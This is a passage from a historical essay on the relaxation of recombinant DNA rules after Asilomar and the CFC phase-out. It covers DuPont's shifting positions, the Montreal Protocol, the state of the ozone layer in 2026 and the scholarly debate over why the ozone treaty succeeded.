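- In December 1978 it lowered many containment requirements, set up a regular procedure for revising the rules and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.
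- In 1980 it reduced containment again and let many scientists notify a local committee instead of the NIH.
- In July 1981 it exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12.
- In April 1982 it eased the rules further but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Baltimore and a colleague had proposed making them voluntary.

Most recombinant DNA experiments were therefore free of the guidelines within about five years of their introduction.

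European scientists helped bring this about. Some had suspected that the Americans were using the pause to keep a promising field to themselves. In 1976 EMBO's committee described the NIH rules as the upper limit of what was necessary. It then approved a French experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory when the United States still required P4. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows how EMBO used such differences to press for looser American rules, then cited the loosened rules to argue against stricter ones in Europe.

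In Britain, by contrast, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group judged experiments case by case, and its members included laboratory employees and members of the public as well as scientists. The organisers of the Ascot meeting did not officially invite the group. Nearly everyone who judged the risk at Ascot was a virologist, and scientists in the field stood to gain from looser rules. Still, the later experiments support the meeting's conclusions.

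### Why Boston's companies accepted city rules

In 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory, even though the city had stricter rules than most. Its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers noted that the political battle there was over, while neighbouring cities were still unpredictable. The city's original rules had lapsed by accident, and Biogen helped revive and rewrite them. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the building.

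Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to avoid Cambridge by opening in neighbouring Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules. It abandoned that plan after about 200 residents came to a meeting. It then opened in Boston, faced another campaign against it and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 1983 even Vellucci was celebrating at the ribbon-cutting for Biogen's new plant and joking about the company's tax payments.

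Scheffler concludes that stable local rules helped the Boston industry grow, partly because banks and landlords wanted proof that a laboratory had city approval. By 2024, 90 communities in the area had their own rules. There is good evidence that the companies came to value predictability, but this does not prove that regulation caused the growth. Cambridge also had two leading universities, and Californian companies prospered while looking for towns with few restrictions. The case shows that firms can accept strict rules when the alternative is uncertainty, but not that strict rules attract them.

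### What Asilomar left out

For the conference's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, historians examined the questions its organisers had excluded, of which weapons were the most serious. Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled biological warfare out of the discussion. The plasmid panel wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. The organisers replaced this with a statement that nobody should do certain experiments with the containment then available, which left open whether better containment would make them acceptable.

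*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union had by then begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. At the end of the conference, a Soviet delegate declared that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Matthew Meselson, who had advised Henry Kissinger on biological weapons, did not attend, and Cobb found no record of an invitation. He would have brought expertise that the meeting lacked, but a paragraph in a scientists' statement would hardly have stopped a secret Soviet programme. In 1982 the NIH's committee also declined to ban weapons work in its guidelines, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it.

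Commerce was also missing from the agenda. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew about the plan. The university argued that a patent would help it control how safely people used the technique. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. A year later, officials were still trying to agree on a policy for patents like Stanford's, as NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) explains.

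The organisers also set aside a wider ethical debate from the 1960s, when scientists and philosophers had argued publicly about cloning, eugenics and altering human heredity. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, finds that Asilomar narrowed this debate to laboratory safety. The wider questions returned in West Germany in the 1980s, where the public debated recombinant DNA together with test-tube babies and embryo research. Narrowing the agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it did not settle the questions that people outside the field cared about.

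The guest list was also narrow. Science for the People, a left-wing group with members in the field, sent a letter demanding that the pause continue until the public had a say, but the participants did not formally discuss the letter. None of the group's members attended, and one member, Jonathan King, said that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been a set-up. Brenner recalled that the graduate students who attended stayed quiet.

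### Responsible self-government, or a way to keep outsiders out

Admirers see Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government, and AI researchers held their own meeting there in 2017. The admirers have good evidence. Scientists publicly questioned their own experiments, stopped some of them without an accident or a court order, and accepted rules that made their work slower and more expensive. The pause held even though many scientists protested, as the National Library of Medicine notes.

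Critics argue that the scientists regulated themselves so that nobody else would. The record also supports this view, since scientists chose the participants and the questions, feared liability and legislation, and later resisted a federal law. But a group can act responsibly even when part of its motive is to avoid outside control.

Cambridge is a better test of whether the public could judge the research, because outsiders with no professional stake in the answer made the decision there. A citizens' board too frightened or ill-informed to judge the research would probably have recommended a ban. After months of study, the board allowed the work under rules close to the NIH's. This weakens the scientists' case for excluding the public. It also suggests that their technical rules were sensible, since the board largely accepted them. Self-government by scientists worked reasonably well for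 laboratory accidents, but it did not fully cover private companies and could not address secret weapons programmes.

### What a small danger can prove

The clean safety record proves little if the danger was small, but the decision to pause still looks defensible. In 1974 nobody could quantify the risk, and some of the experiments that could have measured it were among those that looked dangerous. The pause lasted only seven months and gave scientists time to think. The rules that followed were a greater burden because they required special laboratories and delayed research, but the NIH could relax them once it knew more.

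The relaxation of the rules is harder to interpret because evidence of safety and fear of foreign competition were both reasons for it. The case does not show whether evidence of a real hazard would have convinced scientists to keep the restrictions, or whether competition would have weakened them anyway.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The pause affected a small field, and most of its leaders could fit into one conference centre. The NIH funded much of the work and could impose conditions without a new law. Scientists could substitute weakened bacteria and still do most of the research they wanted. Experts broadly agreed that some precautions were necessary, though they disagreed about the details. No accident had served as a focusing event, and the organisers kept security off the agenda.

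Industry acceptance hardly mattered at first because there was almost no industry. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the new techniques had no practical applications yet. A few years later, companies and universities were racing to clone the insulin gene, and a voluntary pause would have been much harder to arrange.

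## 1974 to 1992: chlorofluorocarbons, from the American aerosol ban to the phase-out

Almost no companies depended on the recombinant DNA experiments that biologists paused in 1974, but a large industry already made and used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs cooled refrigerators, pushed hairspray out of cans, formed the bubbles in insulating foam and cleaned electronic parts. DuPont, the American chemical company that sold them as Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with help from DuPont officials, cites a company estimate that CFC-related industries added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

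### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are nontoxic and nonflammable, and they react with almost nothing. That stability also lets them stay in the air for decades. In 1972 DuPont invited other producers to discuss what became of the gases, because the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of them a year. The British scientist James Lovelock, who had invented an instrument for measuring traces of the gases, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere.

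In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed what would happen next. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, the layer of air about 9 to 30 miles above the ground, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) reacts with an ozone molecule (O₃) to form chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂). When the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom (O), the chlorine comes free again:

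Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst, so it drives the process without being used up. A single atom can therefore destroy large numbers of ozone molecules, and a gas present only in traces could thin the whole ozone layer.

Ozone in the stratosphere screens out more than 99 percent of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Each 1 percent loss of ozone lets about 2 percent more ultraviolet reach the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Molina and Rowland warned that a 10 percent loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States and damage crops.

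CFCs rise so slowly that the damage lags far behind the emissions. Rowland said in 1987 that even if all releases stopped at once, ozone loss would worsen for 20 years, and 40 percent of the CFCs then in the air would still be there in 2100. A government that waited for proof of serious damage would therefore face decades more of it, so acting early meant trusting a prediction.

### Spray makers move before the law

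Molina and Rowland called for a boycott and a ban on sprays that used CFCs for convenience, such as hairspray and deodorant. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, whose own careers included work on ozone policy, report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) that the industry responded harshly. CFC manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

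DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results of research it was helping to fund. In 1975 it also pledged to stop making CFCs if "credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The pledge cost the company nothing at the time and left open who would decide what counted as credible.

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products and a DuPont customer, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Gillette and other consumer companies followed, and advertised their sprays as safe for ozone. This put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, New York required warning labels, and federal agencies proposed to end all nonessential uses of CFCs in sprays.

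CFC releases from American sprays fell by about two-fifths between 1973 and 1977, before the 1978 federal ban. The figures do not show how much of the drop came from shoppers giving up sprays and how much from companies changing propellants. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had stopped using CFCs before the ban. This claim is hard to reconcile with the amount still released in 1977, unless many companies switched in the last months before the ban.

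The ban therefore completed a change that was well under way, and it was cheap because CFC-free sprays cost less. In Mexico, the lower price led the spray industry to organise its own switch, with government support.

The episode hurt DuPont. The change came too fast for the company to bring a less harmful propellant to market. American producers were left with more factories than they needed, so prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade.

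### Why most of Europe kept CFC sprays

Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also banned CFC sprays, but most of Europe refused. European spray makers questioned the science and denied that alternatives existed, but the sprays they sold in the United States after the ban contained no CFCs.

Commercial interest is a better explanation than technical difficulty. The main European producers, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France, kept selling CFCs for sprays after DuPont had lost that market at home. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban. A European government that followed the American example would have made its own companies give up the same business. This doesn't prove what ministers were thinking, and some may have shared ICI's doubts about the science.

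The American ban still had a worldwide effect because the United States had used so many aerosol sprays. World production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. But DuPont learned from the ban that rules in one country could move sales to competitors elsewhere.

### Smaller estimates, and a stall

In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report had predicted an ozone loss of 16 percent, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The lobby's job was easy because the public had lost interest once CFC sprays were gone.

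In reports in 1982 and 1983, the Academy suggested an ozone loss of 2 to 4 percent, down from the 10 to 15 percent scientists had previously expected. President Ronald Reagan's new administration had little sympathy for more regulation in any case.

The remaining uses were also harder to replace, since shoppers could easily do without hairspray but not without a refrigerator. By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several possible replacements for the main CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company had spent about $70 million on this research in the second half of the decade, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It withdrew the funding in the early 1980s. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never compete because they cost more.

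Nobody would buy a more expensive substitute while CFCs were legal, so nobody made one, and without a substitute on the market, regulators had a weak case for banning CFCs.

The small estimates were also less reassuring than they seemed, because the outcome depended on future CFC production, and uses other than sprays were growing fast. DuPont later acknowledged that every model predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their level at the time.

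### The hole over Antarctica

In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and share information. They also created a framework for later agreements, but set no limits on any chemical. The convention mentioned CFCs only in an annex, as one of many substances that might affect the ozone layer.

Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every southern spring since at least 1981. Japanese, British and other stations had recorded a drop of about 20 percent in 1981, but none of the scientists published the result or checked it with the other stations. A satellite also registered low ozone in 1982. A Japanese scientist published the first report in 1984 but did not see how important it was. The scientists most involved in ozone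 policy were not watching Antarctic data closely, because most experts expected a slow, worldwide decline.

By 1987 the Antarctic was losing 40 percent of its ozone each spring over an area the size of the United States. No model had predicted a loss so fast or so large. Joseph Farman, who led the British research, confidently blamed CFCs at press conferences, although nobody had yet shown that they were the cause. Other scientists thought natural processes might explain the ozone hole, and the argument went on for two years.

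Politicians and campaigners moved faster than the scientists. In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups demanded a full phase-out within ten years. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, said that without immediate cuts the country faced an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear accident look like a rubbish fire. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up.

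The hole was an unusually useful focusing event because it was easy to picture, already happening, and over a continent where almost nobody lived. Rowland, who had been calling for a ban since 1974, said that the hole "changed everything" by convincing governments that the problem was real. He may have overstated its effect, since countries had already started a treaty process before they knew about it. But that process had produced no limits on CFCs, and American officials now wanted strict ones.

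Scientists settled the cause of the hole only after the treaty. In autumn 1987, aircraft flying into the hole measured chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, confirmed the link between chlorofluorocarbons and the hole. It also found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had studied how nitrogen compounds destroy ozone.

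### DuPont from 1986 to 1988

In June 1986, with production growing again, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. Continued growth led to significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested, so they concluded that production should stay at its existing level. Senior managers agreed. Steed and the head of the Alliance also believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted decisively.

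DuPont waited for the Alliance to change its position before announcing a new policy in September 1986. In a statement sent with a letter of 26 September, DuPont supported a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, but argued that a limit was prudent because science could not identify a safe rate of growth. The statement did not mention the Antarctic hole. It cited measurements showing no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years.

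According to the same document, neither the market nor regulation had given companies such as DuPont a reason to develop substitutes, but with the right incentives from governments they could introduce them in volume in about five years. This weakened the industry's main defence, because regulators could reasonably set a date for ending CFCs if substitutes were five years away. The EPA and environmental groups pushed for a phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30.

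DuPont had accepted a cap on production but not cuts. When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, company spokeswoman Cathy Forte told the Los Angeles Times that the treaty's reductions were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". DuPont still supported the treaty overall because it expected American rules to be stricter.

The Ozone Trends Panel's findings changed that position. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. As soon as the report came out in March 1988, he and Steed recommended cutting production, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The decision came six months after governments signed the treaty and almost 13 years after the company's pledge.

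DuPont officials insisted that science alone drove the decision. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effects that week. The timing partly supports this account, because the company acted within days of the report. But another executive had argued internally that competitors would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont did not go first, and he wanted the company to get the credit. Managers also knew that the findings would lead governments to speed up the phase-out. They had accepted in 1986 that the future of the business lay in substitutes, so they had little need to discuss the finances that week.

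### Why a worldwide limit suited DuPont

Producers had little profit to protect in existing CFCs. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the most common types, had earned poorly since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give large customers big discounts. Substitutes would sell for more, and fewer companies could compete to make them because they required complex chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment.

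Estimates of the price difference vary:

- DuPont's spokeswoman said in 1987 that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs.
- A team of experts assembled by the EPA that year estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce.
- Maxwell and Briscoe report projected selling prices of five to ten times those of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

Part of the gap may come from comparing production costs with selling prices. CFCs then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so a substitute at five times the price would have cost $6.50 to $8.75, and one at ten times the price $13 to $17.50. Most buyers could tolerate either increase, because the chemical was only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. Manufacturers worried more about having to scrap existing equipment.

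DuPont also expected to be good at making the new chemicals. It had its research from the 1970s to build on and revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty. It then spent more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, the largest effort in the industry. (Its spokeswoman's figure of $15 million spent by September 1987 is far below Falkner's $70 million for the 1970s alone, and may cover only the revived programme.)

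A law that applied only in the United States would have been the worst outcome for DuPont. The aerosol ban had already cost it sales while European rivals kept theirs, and an American law covering refrigeration and foam could have done the same. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, but DuPont's support for it depended on assurances from American officials that no provision would give European producers an advantage.

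European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and that it wanted the treaty to create a market for them. They reluctantly accepted limits on world production, provided that output could still grow somewhat, but Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks. Other observers wondered whether DuPont had changed its position because patents were expiring, which company officials denied.

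DuPont stopped resisting further CFC rules in 1986 mainly because the politics had changed. After the discovery of the ozone hole and renewed growth in CFC use, the company expected to be regulated whatever it did. The prospect of a better business then made shaping the rules more attractive than fighting them. The profit motive does not explain the timing, because CFCs had been a poor business, and substitutes more expensive, since the late 1970s.

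The profits were also uncertain. In 1988 the world market for CFCs was worth $2.7 billion a year, but key substitutes were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Safety tests had just shown that one promising solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont was relying on 134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant that could still have failed its own tests.

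### What governments agreed in Montreal

On 16 September 1987, representatives of 46 countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, and 24 of the countries and the European Commission signed it that day. The treaty first froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required cuts to 20 percent below that level by mid-1994 and 50 percent below it by mid-1999. It also covered halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

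This was much less than the 95 percent cut the United States had requested, and the exceptions weakened it further. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. The Soviet Union could finish CFC plants it was already building, and industrialised countries could produce up to 15 percent more if they exported the extra to developing countries. Doniger calculated that the real reduction would be only about 35 percent.

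The treaty also required members to limit trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Otherwise, a non-member could have taken over the production that members gave up and sold the chemicals to them. The rule also meant that countries that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. This threat was credible from the start because nearly all the main producing countries had signed. Many factories using these chemicals in developing countries also belonged to multinational companies based in member states, or made goods for export to those states.

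Governments could tighten the limits as evidence came in. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, organised panels of experts to advise on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and governments could not censor their findings. The technology panel included people from industry and the armed forces, chosen mainly from organisations that had already promised to give up the chemicals. This selection kept out many who might have called a phase-out impossible, but biased the panel towards optimism.

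### Tightening the treaty in 1990 and 1992

The first obstacle to a full phase-out was a dispute over who should pay for it. Industrialised countries consumed more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, and developing countries argued that they should not have to pay for a problem others had caused. Developing countries' own CFC use was growing quickly, so the treaty could fail if large countries such as China and India stayed out.

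At a London meeting in June 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. Countries qualified if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. Industrialised countries also promised to help with technology but refused to make their companies license it, which protected DuPont and its competitors. These concessions allowed the members to agree to end CFC production by 2000.

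| Agreement | Limit on CFCs | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Consumption halved by 1999 | The main CFCs and halons |
| London, 1990 | Full phase-out by 2000 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Earlier deadlines | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide |

DuPont now used science to argue for a faster phase-out. In 1991 its executives showed the EPA new findings from flights over the Arctic and encouraged the agency to bring the timetable forward. President George H. W. Bush then announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995, five years before the London deadline.

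The producers cooperated on safety while competing for sales. Thirteen of them pooled their toxicity and environmental tests in 1987 and 1988. In 1988, observers did not expect commercial production of 134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, shortly before ICI.

HCFCs also harm ozone, but much less than CFCs do. DuPont and Atochem invested in both HCFCs and chlorine-free hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), whereas ICI concentrated on HFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs, while the United States was more cautious. Governments' positions again resembled those of their leading national companies.

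DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from increasingly scarce CFCs. It also restricted HCFCs, with which DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand, and set an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Electronics companies also found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or skip the cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

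Security arguments also played a part, mainly in carrying out the phase-out. From 1986, armed forces began to treat ozone loss as a security risk. They dropped specifications that had required suppliers to use the chemicals, and they helped develop alternatives, which they shared with other countries.

By 2017, countries had phased out 99 percent of the controlled chemicals, according to Andersen and colleagues. Only about 15 percent of the former uses had moved to HFCs and similar compounds. In the rest, users had switched to different technologies or contained the chemicals better, or the use had disappeared. The range of substitutes was therefore wider than DuPont's chemists had expected when they looked for a close copy of each CFC. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down.

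### The ozone layer in 2026

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor an assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to the last full assessment, in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The next full report is due at the end of 2026 (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

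The ozone hole still varies a good deal with the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributed this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Cold air allows clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions on those clouds speed up ozone destruction.

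The ozone layer is still recovering despite a bad year in 2026. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have declined since about 2000, and Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if those chemicals were still at their peak. On 9 November the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, also said the overall recovery was on track.

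A gap in the original rules could slow the ozone layer's recovery. The Montreal Protocol restricts uses that release ozone-depleting chemicals into the air, but lets companies use them as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other products. Governments assumed that little would escape. Reimann (2026) estimates that about 3.6 percent of feedstock production leaks, compared with 0.5 percent in the reference case, and that production is rising. If this continues, recovery at middle latitudes could come about seven years later, with a range of six to eleven. Reimann told MIT that companies could use other raw materials, stop using these substances or reduce the leaks.

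Developing countries still depend on the Multilateral Fund to carry out the treaty, including its newer limits on HFCs. At their 35th meeting, the members gave the fund just under $1 billion, its largest budget yet, according to the research institute IISD. In November 2026 they agreed on a smaller sum, $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

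## 1989 to 2010: scholars dispute why the ozone agreement succeeded

After governments agreed to end CFC production, scholars began to argue about what had made the agreement possible. Some pointed to costs and benefits, above all for the United States. Others gave more credit to a network of scientists and officials, or to rivalry between chemical companies. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

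### What the American estimates showed

The White House had a rough estimate of the costs and benefits of CFC controls four months before governments signed the treaty. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) compared the value of preventing fatal skin cancers with the cost of controls. Moore estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 percent would prevent about 992,900 deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. He valued this at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, a benefit valued at $106 billion. The calculation assumed that people would not change their behaviour to protect themselves. Counting cataracts and nonfatal cancers, which it left out, would have raised the benefits.

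Scholars usually cite a fuller analysis that the EPA finished in August 1988. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) rested on these main assumptions:

- Without controls, CFC use would grow by about 4 percent a year until 2000 and 2.5 percent a year until 2050, then level off.
- That growth would destroy half the ozone layer by 2100.
- Preventing a death was worth $3 million, and this value would rise with incomes.
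- Future costs and benefits counted for 2 percent less with each year of delay (the discount rate).
- Under a treaty, participation would reach 94 percent in other developed countries and 65 percent in developing ones.

On these assumptions, ozone loss would kill about 3.7 million Americans born before 2075, and preventing those deaths accounted for 96 percent of the treaty's estimated benefit. The EPA also considered what would happen if the United States carried out the treaty's cuts alone. The results give a simple payoff table, in billions of 1985 dollars of net benefit to the United States:

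| | Other countries restrict CFCs | Other countries do not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restricts CFCs** | 3,554 | 1,352 |
| **United States does not** | No estimate | 0 |

The restrictions cost the United States $21 billion whether it acted alone or under a treaty. Acting alone would have brought benefits of $1,373 billion, or about $65 for every dollar spent, mainly by delaying the damage. U.S. action alone would have reduced ozone loss in 2050 from 15.7 to 10.4 percent. By 2100, growing use of the chemicals in other countries would have offset nearly all of that gain, leaving a loss of 49 percent instead of 50. With a treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2 percent.

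The EPA did not estimate what the United States would gain by leaving the CFC cuts to other countries. Staying out would have paid better than joining only if American participation added less than $21 billion to the benefits. That seems unlikely, because the value of the American lives saved fell by $75 billion when the EPA assumed lower participation by other countries, and the United States was itself one of the largest users of CFCs.

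### Why this was not a prisoner's dilemma

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein argues that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, the most important country in the negotiations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by not restricting, whatever the others do, yet they all end up worse off than if they had all restricted. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from restricting ozone-depleting chemicals even if it had acted alone.

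This conclusion is fairly robust, but the estimates are not, and they depend most on the discount rate. At 2 percent, a dollar of benefit a century away counts as 14 cents today, and at 6 percent as less than a third of a cent. Raising the rate from 2 to 6 percent cut the value of the lives the treaty would save from $3,440 billion to $54 billion, against costs of $5 billion. The EPA did not repeat this test for unilateral action. If acting alone still brought 38 percent of the treaty's benefit, as it did at 2 percent, it would have been worth about $21 billion, or four times its cost. The share would probably have been higher at 6 percent, because the benefits of acting alone come earlier.

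Sunstein also gives a lower worldwide estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, in which the treaty prevents 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060. That is less than a tenth of the number the EPA expected in the United States alone, partly because the estimates cover different periods and the EPA expected most of the ozone loss after 2050. Even on the lower figures, the worldwide benefits exceed the costs by about $900 billion.

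Opponents put the costs higher. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, estimated that the phase-out would cost American users of refrigeration and air conditioning $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. The estimate was for ending production by 1996, a much faster and deeper cut than the EPA had analysed. Even the higher figure is far below the $1,373 billion benefit the EPA expected if the United States acted alone.

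### Whether the estimates changed policy

The EPA's 1988 figures can't have influenced the treaty, because even the first draft of that analysis came out three months after the signing, but Moore's memo arrived in time. In spring 1987 the EPA wanted strict controls and the White House budget office was sceptical. Sunstein quotes a senior participant who called the economists' study "a major break" in this dispute. Notes dated 20 May in the files of the cabinet-level Domestic Policy Council (1987) start from the aim of a policy whose benefits outweigh its costs, then describe the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous". DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role.

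But the State Department had drawn up principles for a treaty in November 1986, six months before the memo. The Senate also voted 80 to 2 in 1987 for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50 percent and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The estimates therefore probably helped an existing strict position survive an internal challenge.

They also explain the treaty's existence better than its strictness. The EPA's figures imply that a worldwide freeze, roughly what European governments wanted, would have given the United States 93 percent of the treaty's net benefit. Each further cut was worth more than it cost, but the calculation does not explain why American negotiators first asked for a 95 percent cut. Sunstein, drawing on the historian Edward Parson, credits a group of officials who took an extreme position and held it through months of opposition.

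Participants wrote much of this history. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes the issue's contributors as scientists, diplomats, regulators, activists and scholars closely involved in protecting the ozone layer. They know what happened in the meetings but may overrate their own part.

### Why countries still needed a treaty

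Even if the United States stood to gain by acting alone, one reason for it to want an agreement was that its net benefit in the payoff table was more than two and a half times as large if others joined. Other countries had different payoffs. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, so many developing countries had less to gain, and they wanted payment for giving up a useful chemical. European governments might have settled for a freeze. Sunstein adds that the negotiations spread information about the risks and about substitutes.

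The economist Barrett (1998) argues that the hard part of international cooperation is discouraging free riders, not making members comply, because countries can decline to join a treaty that does not suit them. On this view, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and payments mattered because they made staying out less attractive, even though the United States needed no inducement to join.

Some economists went further and argued that the treaty only wrote down cuts that countries would have made anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* tested this by estimating, from countries' behaviour before the treaty, the emissions they would have chosen without it. It compared those emissions with the path the treaty required and found that the treaty did make a difference. This result depends on how well past behaviour predicts what governments would have done after the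 discovery of the ozone hole. Some would probably have tightened their rules in response even without a treaty, and a projection from earlier years could miss that.

### The Kyoto contrast and two replies

Sunstein's other case is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrial countries agreed to limit greenhouse gases. Prominent studies suggested that the United States would lose on balance even if every party complied, and it stayed out. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by Orszag and Dinan, collects estimates of the damage from 2.5°C of warming. These fit Sunstein's argument for the largest emitters, with losses of 0.45 percent of national output for the United States and 0.22 percent for China, compared with 2.83 percent for Europe, which supported the treaty. They fit less well for India and Russia. India had the most to lose, at 4.93 percent, but refused limits on its emissions.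 Russia stood to gain from the warming, yet its ratification brought the treaty into force. Sunstein's theory can explain both decisions by counting India's poverty and the surplus emission permits that Russia could sell, but each added factor makes the theory less useful for prediction.

Drawing on his experience as a government official between 1992 and 2001, Magraw replied in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis had much influence on American policy towards Kyoto. Agencies took positions that reflected their legal duties and values, Congress was hostile to regulation, and the George W. Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush why he would not sign, Bush reportedly said it "wouldn't be cool". Magraw also pointed out that the Senate never voted on the treaty, because neither Bush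 nor Bill Clinton submitted it. According to Barrett, some senators had asked for a vote so they could reject the treaty.

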